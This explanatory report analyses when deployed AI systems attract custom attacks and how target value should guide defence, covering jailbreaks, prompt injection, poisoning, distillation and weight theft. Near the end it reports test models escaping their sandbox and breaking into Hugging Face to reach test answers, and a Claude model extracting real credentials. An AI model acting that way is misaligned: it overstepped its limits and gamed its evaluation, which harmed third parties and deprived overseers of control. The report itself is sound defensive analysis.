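# Which deployed AI systems attract custom-built attacks, and how target value should guide defence

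## Custom-built and mass attacks on AI systems

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make the system do something its operator has ruled out, or to take something valuable from it, such as the data it can reach or the model itself. Most attempts take little effort, such as pasting a prompt from a forum into a chatbot. A few attackers spend weeks, or large sums, on one system. Hardly any organisation has the resources to defend every AI system it runs against that much effort, so it helps to predict which systems will attract it.

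*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) sorts attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. An attack that requires work for each target is not scalable, because its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. The same distinction applies to attacks on AI systems. In a mass attack, the attacker builds the attack once and tries it on many targets, and it can be profitable even if it fails on most of them. In a custom attack, the attacker designs the attack for one AI system or a small family of systems, and so cannot spread the cost over many unrelated targets.

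Bulk phishing is the standard mass attack. The sender emails fake messages to people they haven't studied, hoping to trick them into giving up passwords. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

In the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, by contrast, much of the attackers' work over the preceding year, such as learning the bank's internal network and opening accounts for the money, served that one theft. At least one person at the bank opened the attackers' infected documents, and the attackers then moved from computer to computer through the bank's network. A year passed between the first email and the theft, apparently because the attackers needed time to arrange escape routes for the money, according to the BBC's *The Lazarus heist*. Accomplices opened four accounts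 at a bank branch in Manila in May 2015. In February 2016 the attackers issued more than 30 transfer orders totalling nearly $1 billion, and four of them, worth $81 million, went through, as DW's *North Korean cyber robbery* recounts. US prosecutors later charged an alleged member of the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that they tie to the North Korean government.

The heist also began with a phishing email, so whether an attack is custom depends on how much the attacker spends per target rather than on the technique. Some attacks start as mass attacks and become custom. Herley's example is the "Nigerian prince" fraud, which starts as spam to millions and turns into slow manual persuasion of the few who answer. AI is also moving the boundary between the two. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which follows hackers, described attackers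 asking language models to map a company's departments and senior staff to write more convincing lures. If a model does that research for pennies, an email that looks personal can cost little more than spam.

### What the attacker holds afterwards

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and surround them with filters, monitoring and account checks. A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. In one crude jailbreak, a group of hackers told Google's Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, then asked for help finding flaws in routers. Finding a jailbreak can take far more work on one system than on another. A successful attacker gets a method that keeps producing answers until the developer closes the gap or bans the account, but does not get the model or anybody else's data.

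In **prompt injection**, an attacker targets an AI system that is serving someone else. The attacker hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page, an email or a code file, hoping it will follow them. If it does, the attacker can use the victim's assistant, including its files and permissions, often for no longer than one task. The attacker may only want the system to refuse a task. SiliconANGLE reported that attackers have filled malicious code with extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI security scanner would refuse to read the file and miss the malware in it. The term is used loosely, and Google's analysts also apply it to the router prompt. It is still worth distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the attacker is the system's own user rather than an outsider.

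**Data poisoning** means planting material in what a system learns from or retrieves to change its behaviour. The US standards institute NIST (2025) considers it difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The documented cases involve systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Around 2016, for example, attackers sent millions of emails to Google to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. A successful attack creates a flaw that the attacker knows about and the operator does not, and the flaw lasts until someone finds it or retraining happens to remove it.

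**Distillation** is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can also do it without permission, by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training on the replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this. The resulting model has some of the original's abilities but, Anthropic argues, is unlikely to keep its safeguards.

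**Weight theft** gives an attacker a permanent copy of the whole model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it without the developer, with no account to lose and no outside filter. Running a large model still takes a lot of computing power, but some thieves may not want to run it. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it paid.

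### The systems under comparison

Nearly anyone can use a general chatbot, so attackers can test prompts on it until the provider bans their accounts. A prompt that works for one person will often work for others, which makes it useful for mass attacks.

Restricted high-capability models are those that their developers judge good enough at something dangerous, such as finding software flaws, to limit who may use them or to put much stricter safeguards around them. An attacker who gets past these protections may gain a capability that is not available anywhere else. Access can also be restricted by country. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China.

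The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own or rented machines. NTIA, a US government agency, pointed out that this limits the developer's ability to monitor use. Attackers have no need to steal the weights, and they have little reason to pay for a jailbreak when they control the whole system. Open-weight models matter more as substitutes, meaning other models, tools or targets that give an attacker much the same thing. A business that builds a product on an open-weight model can still suffer poisoning or prompt injection.

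Coding and office agents use tools to run code, read and send mail, and sometimes move money. They appeal to attackers mostly because of what they can reach. Through early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that frontier models were highly resistant to direct compromise and that attackers instead targeted the add-ons and connectors around them. For example, attackers uploaded malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, an agent with broad access to its user's computer, and waited for someone to install them. Google's analysts call this approach opportunistic, so even high-value systems can face attacks that weren't tailored to them.

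The last group is internal assistants, which answer staff questions from an organisation's own documents or code. Outsiders may not know such an assistant exists, and they usually need some access to the company's systems before they can reach it. Once in, they could use it to find and collect sensitive files far faster than by hand. An employee may not have to break in. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that internal tools with wide access can show people information they have no authority to see.

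### Who attacks, and with what

That study, by the US research organisation RAND, covers the theft of AI developers' technical secrets. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional hacker, opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
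| Crime syndicate, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| State agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
| Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

These figures are rough upper limits for serious break-ins, and a jailbreak takes far fewer resources. They are also a little misleading for states. RAND's earlier *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cautioned that a state maintains and reuses its tools, so each additional attack costs it much less than the full price. A state may therefore be able to afford an attack that looks too expensive on paper.

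Hobbyists mostly want amusement, a reputation among their peers, or a chatbot that does not refuse. Criminals want money, and AI gives them several ways to make it besides extortion. Some sell stolen AI accounts, and Mitchell reports that average underground prices for these more than doubled in 2026. Others use jailbreaks to resell access to commercial models. Google's analysts found that a service called Xanthorox posed as an independent model but ran on jailbroken commercial ones.

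Rival developers want the capability itself, sooner and more cheaply than they could build it. They don't fit the table well because a large AI company can outspend any crime syndicate, and it could sensibly spend up to what it would cost to develop the same capability in-house.

States want intelligence, military advantage and progress for their own industries, and they can wait for results. A China-linked group stole data from US and Canadian research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025, according to CP24's *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). The group sought information on artificial intelligence, defence intelligence, unmanned vehicles and medical research.

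Ideological groups, from hacktivists to terrorist organisations, want to cause disruption, attract attention or do harm. Their budgets vary widely and their gains have no market price, so they are the hardest group to include in a profit calculation.

Insiders may have almost no money, but they have access that an outsider would pay a great deal for. RAND puts them in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment. Some insiders act from a grievance or for cash, and others act for somebody else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and planted job candidates among the ways to gain inside access, so a state or a competitor can spend part of its budget on getting an insider.

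### Attacking an AI system and misusing one

People often use "AI attacks" to mean both attacks on an AI system and the use of an AI system to attack something else. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate risks in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, and Google's analysts now report them under separate headings.

Confusing attacks on AI systems with attacks that use them distorts the picture of who targets what. In the February 2026 edition of its series, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks, though such groups used Gemini heavily. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used it to research defence companies and their job roles, and an Iranian group gave it a target's biography to devise a persona that would get a reply. Counting these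 uses as attacks on AI would make Gemini seem to be under heavy attack by foreign governments, whereas counting only attempts to break the system or steal from it would leave, for that year, private companies and researchers who were trying to copy it.

A jailbreak often belongs on both lists. The hackers with the router prompt were attacking Gemini's safeguards to find flaws in other companies' devices, and their gain would come from the later break-in. How much a jailbreak is worth to such attackers therefore depends on how much more the model would help with the second attack than a weaker model that never refuses. Misusing a chatbot also mainly harms third parties who may never have used it, whereas hijacking an agent harms the agent's user.

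Misuse does not require a jailbreak. Hackers often ask language models for the same help with research and troubleshooting that other users ask for. Suspected state hackers have also installed an open-weight model inside their victims' cloud accounts, where it ran on the victims' computing power and avoided some of the monitoring on commercial services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. A few cases are hard to classify. In one, Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, investigated a password-stealing program that used an AI tool already on the victim's machine, which the attacker could access after breaking into the computer.

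### The order of work

Predicting which systems will attract custom-built attacks starts with modelling when such an attack gains the attacker more than the money and effort it takes. The next step is to estimate target value, which is what success is worth to a given attacker beyond what they could get more easily elsewhere. If a good free substitute exists, target value can be close to zero, even for an impressive system.

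The next step is to estimate attack cost, which covers money, computing, skilled time and the risk of punishment. Each kind of attack needs a separate estimate, since a model that is very hard to jailbreak may sit inside an agent that is easy to hijack. The estimates then have to be compared with attacks that companies and government agencies have observed. Those that hold up can be used to rank deployments. The defence budget is based on this ranking, with an allowance for displacement, the movement of attackers from a hardened target to a weaker one.

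## The attacker's calculation: when a custom attack pays

An attacker who works for money has reason to attempt a custom attack only if the expected takings exceed the cost. Write *p* for the probability of success, *V* for the target value and *C* for the attack cost. On average, the attack makes money when

*p* × *V* > *C*

and breaks even when the two sides are equal. The cost has to include the hours spent choosing a target and turning stolen access into money. It also includes the risk of punishment, priced at whatever the attacker would pay to avoid it.

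Dividing both sides by *V* shows that an attack pays when the ratio of its cost to the target's value is smaller than *p*. An attack that costs a fifth of what success is worth has to work more than one time in five. Guo and colleagues expect frontier AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly for economic reasons. AI can make the condition easier to meet by making attacks cheaper or by making them succeed more often.

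A profitable attack may still not be worth an attacker's time. Skilled people can only do so much, and a custom attack has to beat whatever else they could be doing. If *A* is the profit from the attacker's best alternative, the attacker chooses the custom attack when

*p* × *V* − *C* > *A*, which is the same as *V* > (*C* + *A*) / *p*

An alternative here means a different job the attackers could do instead. Unlike a substitute, which lowers *V*, it raises the value a target needs before they will attack it.

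For many criminals the best alternative is a mass attack, which has a profit of

*N* × (*s* × *g* − *c*) − *F*

Here *F* is the fixed cost of building the attack, *N* the number of targets, *c* the cost of trying each one, *s* the share of targets on which the attack succeeds and *g* the average gain per victim. Suppose a gang spends $40,000 building an attack and one cent on each of a million targets, for a total of $50,000. The attack succeeds on one target in a thousand, and each of these 1,000 victims yields $100, so the gang makes a profit of $50,000.

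Suppose the gang could also spend $20,000 on a custom attack that succeeds one time in five. The custom attack would break even at a target value of $100,000. But if the gang can run only one of the two attacks, the custom attack also has to make up for the $50,000 profit the other would bring, so the target has to be worth $350,000. The gang would therefore not run the custom attack on a system worth $200,000, even though it would be profitable on average.

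The $350,000 threshold assumes that both attacks take equally long. If the custom attack takes one week and the mass attack takes four, the gang gives up only $12,500 in profit from mass attacks, and the threshold drops to $162,500. The threshold is also more sensitive to the chance of success than to the cost. Doubling the cost of the custom attack to $40,000 raises the threshold from $350,000 to $450,000, while halving the chance of success to one in ten raises it to $700,000.

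These numbers are invented, but economists and security researchers have measured some of the terms for ordinary cybercrime, and their results help explain why custom attacks are rare.

### Reach against value

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares an attacker who automates everything with one who has the same budget but puts effort into each victim. It draws on a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who put an hour of minimum-wage work into each victim could reach 386 people, so the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

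To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker has to succeed more often, take more from each victim, or both. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% fell for personalised ones. That 4.5-fold improvement is tiny compared with the spammer's advantage in reach, which is a factor of 100,000 or more. Spam succeeds so rarely that a very skilled attacker might conceivably close the gap through success rate alone, but Herley considers this a poor strategy because mass attackers flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers. This pushes prices down, while the targeted attacker's cost per victim stays the same.

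The better strategy is to go after victims who are worth far more than average. This works only if value is concentrated in a few targets and, as *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds, the attacker can see which ones they are. Wealth is concentrated in this way, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Spending effort on anyone else would lower the targeted attacker's return.

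AI systems differ a good deal in how visible their value is. Developers announce their most capable models and publish their test scores. An internal assistant with access to a company's merger plans might be worth more to a thief than many public chatbots, but an outsider may not know it exists. Custom attacks by outsiders should therefore be more common on systems whose value is obvious than on equally valuable systems that outsiders don't know about.

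In the later paper on scale, Herley works out how good an attacker's information has to be. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find outward signs that are 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Even mammograms, which doctors have had decades to refine, flag women with cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women without it. An attacker with weaker signs can still make money by attacking only the most obvious prospects, but then misses most of the profitable ones. To learn what profitable victims have in common, the attacker also needs to have found many of them already.

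This uncertainty can greatly raise the gang's threshold. If only one in ten promising systems holds anything valuable, and the gang finds out only after paying for the attack, its chance of a payoff drops from one in five to one in fifty, and the threshold rises from $350,000 to $3.5 million.

### Why most weak systems go unharmed

A system that is too ordinary to attract a custom attack may still be weak enough to fall to a mass attack, yet most weak systems escape mass attacks too. Florêncio and Herley try to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They cite one survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and another in which about 20% used a pet's name or a significant date. But estimates of the share of users who had an account hijacked each year were below 5%.

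Their explanation starts from the difference between attacking one person and attacking a crowd. Someone who is after a particular victim looks for the method with the best chance of success for its cost, so the victim is only as safe as their weakest point. A mass attacker chooses one method and tries it on everybody. The return depends on how well the whole crowd resists that method:

expected profit = (1 − *f*) × (sum over all targets of chance of success × gain) − cost of the whole attack

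where *f* is the probability that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud. A person with a terrible password can be safe simply because too few other people have made the same mistake.

Florêncio and Herley use the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Suppose 1% of customers do this, an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and it can find the bank username for 1%. All three conditions hold for one person in a million. Anyone can think of this attack, so suppose 100 attackers try it. They all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. Each attacker's average return per person attacked is then 100 million times smaller than the $100 they might have expected from a single vulnerable customer with that much in the bank.

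Some attacks work well but go unused because criminals have an easier option. Researchers found a way to make European payment terminals accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves had little need for it, since the same terminals accepted American cards, which had no PIN. In the formula, the attack had a high *p* and a positive profit, but *A* was higher.

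The same reasoning applies to AI deployments. A carelessly configured assistant may be safe if its flaw is rare, just as the dog's name is. But thousands of products can run on the same underlying model, and a jailbreak or hidden instruction that works on one may work on many others. These products share a weakness, like people with the same password, so an attack that would be unprofitable against any one of them could be profitable as a mass attack. A deployment valuable enough to attract its own attacker isn't protected by being one of many, whether its flaw is rare or shared.

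### Attackers who avoid new work

Even a successful mass attacker has to decide when to write a new exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, assumes that this takes considerable effort and that an attacker will put it off for as long as existing exploits bring in enough money. Security teams, by contrast, often assume that attackers will sooner or later exploit every known flaw.

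In their model an attacker already has exploits that reach a share *θ*₁ of *N* systems, and a new one would increase this to *θ*₂. Each compromised system earns *r* on average. Patches and antivirus updates take systems out of reach at a rate *λ*, and the attacker discounts future income at a rate *δ*. If developing the new exploit costs *C*, an attacker looking one step ahead will postpone it indefinitely when

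*C* / (*r* × *N*) > [*δ* / (*λ* + *δ*)] × (*θ*₂ − *θ*₁)

The left side is the development cost as a share of what the attacker would earn if every system were compromised. The right side is the extra share of systems that the new exploit would reach, scaled down to allow for patching. If there are a million systems worth $1 each, the new exploit reaches another 5% of them, and the scaling factor is one half, the attacker would pay at most $25,000 for the exploit. If the new flaw is in a software version that the attacker can already exploit, *θ*₂ equals *θ*₁ and the attacker would pay nothing.

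Allodi and his co-authors derived several predictions from this and tested them on attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, covering up to three years per machine. They compared pairs of attacks on the same machine to see whether the later attack used the same flaw. A new flaw became more likely than the old one only after more than two years. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Attackers also favoured easily exploited flaws and mostly used one exploit per software version.

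The clearest exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7 that attackers used against the same version. The researchers compared published exploit code for the two and found that one was essentially a rearrangement of the other with different variable names. The second exploit took almost no effort to make, and the model allows for a second exploit against the same version only in that situation.

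Server software did not clearly fit the prediction, and the regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The data also cover mass attacks on conventional software, and the paper leaves open whether targeted attackers behave in the same way. Still, attackers who already have a working jailbreak for a model would probably put little effort into finding another for the same version. Once the developer closes the first jailbreak, it no longer brings them any return, so they have more reason to look for a new one.

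### Tailoring an attack to each victim

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, ask what happens when a language model does the work that used to require a person for each victim. They use what they call a toy economic model:

value of an attack = profit per exploit × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Until recently, an attacker had to choose between studying one rich victim and treating millions of victims alike. Ransomware typically takes the second approach, locking every victim's files because almost everyone wants them back, even though a particular victim might pay much more to keep something private. With a language model, the attacker could read each victim's files and find the most profitable threat, which would raise the profit per exploit. The attacker could also use the model to find flaws in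 obscure software, which would lower the cost of developing exploits enough to make programs with few users worth attacking.

The researchers tested the first idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. Scanning all the emails cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest language models. The researchers estimated that the extra expense would pay for itself if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

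They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's correspondence and asked it to describe everyone that person was emailing. Without further help, it correctly identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague, a secret that a blackmailer could use. Processing all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. That is far too much for spam, but it could be reasonable for an attacker who has already broken into someone's computer.

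For the second idea, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, including three severe ones. The model's fees came to $270, or $90 for each severe flaw. That excludes the labour of checking the 54 reports by hand, which was necessary because the model could not yet develop the exploits itself. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack was still too expensive to be practical but would become practical because prices were falling quickly. GPT-4o mini was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and better at finding passwords.

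These experiments concern the use of AI against ordinary software and people, but the arithmetic also matters for attacks on AI systems. Cheaper tailoring can keep some attackers using mass attacks for longer. Suppose the gang with the mass attack spends an extra $5 per victim on having a language model read the stolen files, and this raises the average takings from $100 to $130. Its profit rises from $50,000 to $75,000. The $20,000 custom attack now has to beat that higher profit, so its threshold rises from $350,000 to $475,000. The effect on any one system depends on which kind of attack improves faster.

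### When expertise stops being scarce

In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a security company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, makes a more serious objection to ranking systems by their value. It argues that most organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity" without realising it. A software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion, even if its defences are poor, because the few people capable of one have more valuable targets. AI models are now taking over some of the hardest steps, such as finding flaws and writing exploits. This changes the economics of an attack even when a human still directs it, because the human can finish it much faster. On this view, small companies will become worthwhile targets for attacks that used to be reserved for large ones.

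Costs have fallen. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, collects figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. The model built a working exploit chain for a known Linux kernel flaw in about a day, for under $2,000. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system over about 1,000 runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total. At these prices, lucavauda argues, choosing the right target matters less than how many attempts an attacker can afford, and a small business is "in the same market" as a multinational.

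Attackers may not need the most expensive models. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, says in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models can overtake the leading ones when users give them more time.

In the worked example, if the gang could run as many attacks as it liked, taking on a custom attack would no longer mean giving up the mass attack, so *A* would drop out of the formula. If the custom attack also cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, with the same one-in-five chance of success, the threshold would be $2,000 divided by one fifth, or $10,000.

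| Cost of the custom attack | Gang can run only one attack | No limit on the gang's time |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| $2,000 | $260,000 | $10,000 |

A tenfold cut in cost alone would lower the threshold only from $350,000 to $260,000. Removing the limit on the gang's time by itself would lower it more, but it falls to $10,000 only with both changes. So the objection depends heavily on whether AI removes every bottleneck or only the shortage of hacking skill.

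Some bottlenecks will probably survive language models. Even before these models arrived, turning access into money was harder than getting access. Herley notes that bank thieves needed "money mules", people who forward stolen funds before the bank can reverse the transfer, and that each mule was good for only one or two uses. Stolen bank logins therefore sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. An attacker who can hack accounts cheaply but has few mules will still use the mules on the richest accounts. The attacker also does best by using any other scarce resource where it brings in the most money, whether that resource is people to negotiate with each extortion victim, computing time, or accounts on a commercial AI service.

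Competition also limits what cheap attacks can earn. *Small World*, a paper on attackers who pursue the same victims, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one could alone. If AI gives everyone the same $2,000 attack and ten successful gangs split the proceeds from each target, each gang needs a target worth $100,000 rather than $10,000.

A system's value should also determine how long an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt costs $20, another attempt against a system worth $10,000 is worthwhile as long as it has at least a one-in-500 chance of success, while for a system worth $10 million, a one-in-500,000 chance is enough. Persistence can be very effective even when each attempt will probably fail. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts cost $2,000 and have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

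Real attempts are seldom independent. An AI agent that learns from a failure can improve its chances on the next attempt, while a defence that reliably blocks one essential step will stop every attempt that depends on it. lucavauda gives an example from a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts at the most severe type of exploit, while leading US models succeeded in 20 of 41. If Kimi K3 lacked the ability altogether, more attempts would not have helped much. Such a limit may not last, however. lucavauda reports that another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, more than doubled its predecessor's score on a related test the following month.

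Ranking systems by value is still a reasonable guide to which ones attackers will target first and where they will persist, but not to which ones they will leave alone. As the value needed to justify a custom attack falls, many systems that used to be below that threshold become worth attacking. Irregular's evidence comes from tests of what models can do, and it doesn't establish that criminals have already moved to smaller targets. The company's argument is strongest as a warning against treating low value as a permanent defence.

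### Attackers who are not after money

Most of these models assume a financial motive. The work-averse attacker model is an exception, because Allodi and his co-authors count admiration on hacker forums as a reward alongside money. Carlini and colleagues exclude attackers driven by curiosity, ideology, disruption, espionage or national security. One of their examples is the group that broke into the US Department of Justice website in 1996 and renamed it the "Department of Injustice". The site had no resale value and appealed to the group because of who owned it. Florêncio and Herley would call this vandalism, in which the victim may lose far more than the attacker gains. Estimating what a thief could sell is therefore of little use in judging the risk from such attackers.

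People seeking status also skip the hardest part of the business, which is turning an attack into cash. A screenshot of a famous chatbot saying something forbidden is enough to impress their friends. They may also enjoy the work, so the hours a criminal would see as a drawback can be part of the appeal. For this group, a system's fame is probably a better guide to whether they will target it than its market value.

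The formula also applies to states in principle, because they have limited skilled staff and must give up one operation to carry out another. But *V* is harder to estimate when the prize is military advantage or knowledge of a rival's plans. An observer can sometimes infer it from what the state spent and the odds it expected. If a state spends $1 million on an attack with a one-in-five chance of success, it presumably values success at $5 million or more. This requires knowing both figures, and it is of little use for predicting the first attack.

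The formula could hardly have predicted an intrusion that took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a standard set of problems and reduced safeguards. The models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they were looking for the test answers and worked their way to the production database that held them. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

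OpenAI's models first exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, to reach the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they then carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

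No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target or stood to gain from the break-in. There was no ransom demand and no buyer, and lucavauda notes that when the agents issued potentially destructive commands, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A model under test could use a set of test answers to get a better score, but a defender ranking the company's databases by resale value would probably have put those answers near the bottom. The models also paid nothing for failed attempts, so expense did not restrain them as it would a criminal gang.

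Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents involving real systems. In one, lucavauda reports, a Claude model got into a real company's production systems and extracted credentials. The company happened to share its name with the exercise's fictional target.

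## Estimating what a system is worth to an attacker

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on the target value, *V*, which a defender has to estimate from the outside. One way is to list what the system exposes, identify the attackers who want each item, estimate what they would gain from it, and subtract what they could gain from a substitute. Most AI systems expose at least one of five things.

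| What the system exposes | Who is likely to want it | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, such as finding software flaws | Criminals, states, terrorist groups | Open-weight models, less guarded commercial models, human experts |
| The model itself | Rival developers, states | Open-weight models, building a similar model in-house |
| Private data | Extortionists, spies, competitors | Copies of the same data in mailboxes or shared folders |
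| Authority to act, such as paying invoices or changing code | Fraudsters, ransomware gangs, states | The account of an employee with the same powers |
| Influence over an audience | Scammers, propagandists | Adverts, fake accounts, manipulated search results |

For a given attacker,

*V* = *G* − *S*

where *G* is everything the attacker gains from a successful attack and *S* is what the best substitute would bring after expenses. If one break-in yields both data and the power to make payments, *G* includes both. Gains to different attackers should not be added together, because each attacker decides separately whether the attack is worthwhile.

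Suppose a company's accounting agent can approve payments of up to $50,000 a day and can read suppliers' bank details. A fraud gang expects to steal $100,000 over two days before anyone notices, and to lose 40% of it to bank reversals and middlemen, which leaves $60,000. The bank details would bring in another $20,000. But the gang could also get those details by breaking into an employee's mailbox for $5,000, so this substitute is worth $15,000 after expenses. The agent's target value is therefore $80,000 minus $15,000, or $65,000.

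The gang's custom attack from the earlier example cost $20,000 and worked one time in five, so it broke even at $100,000 and would lose money on this agent. If the company doubled the agent's payment limit, the target value would rise to $125,000 and the attack would become profitable, though the gang might still have a more profitable option. If the agent runs on a rented commercial model, a rival AI developer would gain almost nothing from attacking it, since the company does not hold the model's weights.

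Another company's bank account belongs with the alternative jobs, *A* in the earlier formula. It is not a substitute, because the gang can rob both companies, and counting it in both places would subtract it twice.

### The lead over open-weight models

Substitutes matter most for jailbreaks, because the value of a frontier model's answers depends on what an attacker can get without a jailbreak. Substitutes include open-weight models, rival commercial models with looser safeguards, and sometimes the same developer's older models.

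Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured closed models' lead over open-weight models in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were also two to six months behind when they came out.

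Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

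In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

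These lags limit how long a jailbreak stays valuable. Suppose the frontier model's lead is worth $30,000 a month to a criminal group and an open-weight model will catch up in six months. A jailbreak that is ready on launch day is worth at most $180,000. If the group needs four months to develop it, only two months of the lead remain, worth $60,000. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after two weeks of use, the group gains about $15,000. The true figures would be lower, since open-weight models catch up gradually. Using the three-month general lag instead would give a launch-day value of $90,000.

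Each of a leading developer's models loses value within months, but the developer can remain an attractive target for years because releasing a better model restores its lead.

A lag in months is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do with the older ability. Kimi K3 never managed the most severe type of exploit in the government assessment mentioned earlier, so an attacker who needed one could not use it as a substitute, however short the lag. For other work, the substitutes are already good enough. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 work from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

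Substitutes can also be cheaper to run. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to hinder their use. For tasks like these, a criminal would spend more using the closed model even if the jailbreak were free, unless somebody else was paying for the account.

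Government oversight may not narrow this choice. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for cyber risk reviews covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly not yet open ones.

### Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic used the same subtraction in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published in 2026 to give developers and governments common terms for describing how dangerous a jailbreak is. The first two of its four axes correspond to target value, and the other two to the effort an attack takes, with a high score meaning little effort.

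| Axis | What earns a high score | What it measures for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes even experts well beyond their existing tools | Value |
| Breadth of capability gain | One technique works on many tasks or targets | Value |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Cost |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Cost |

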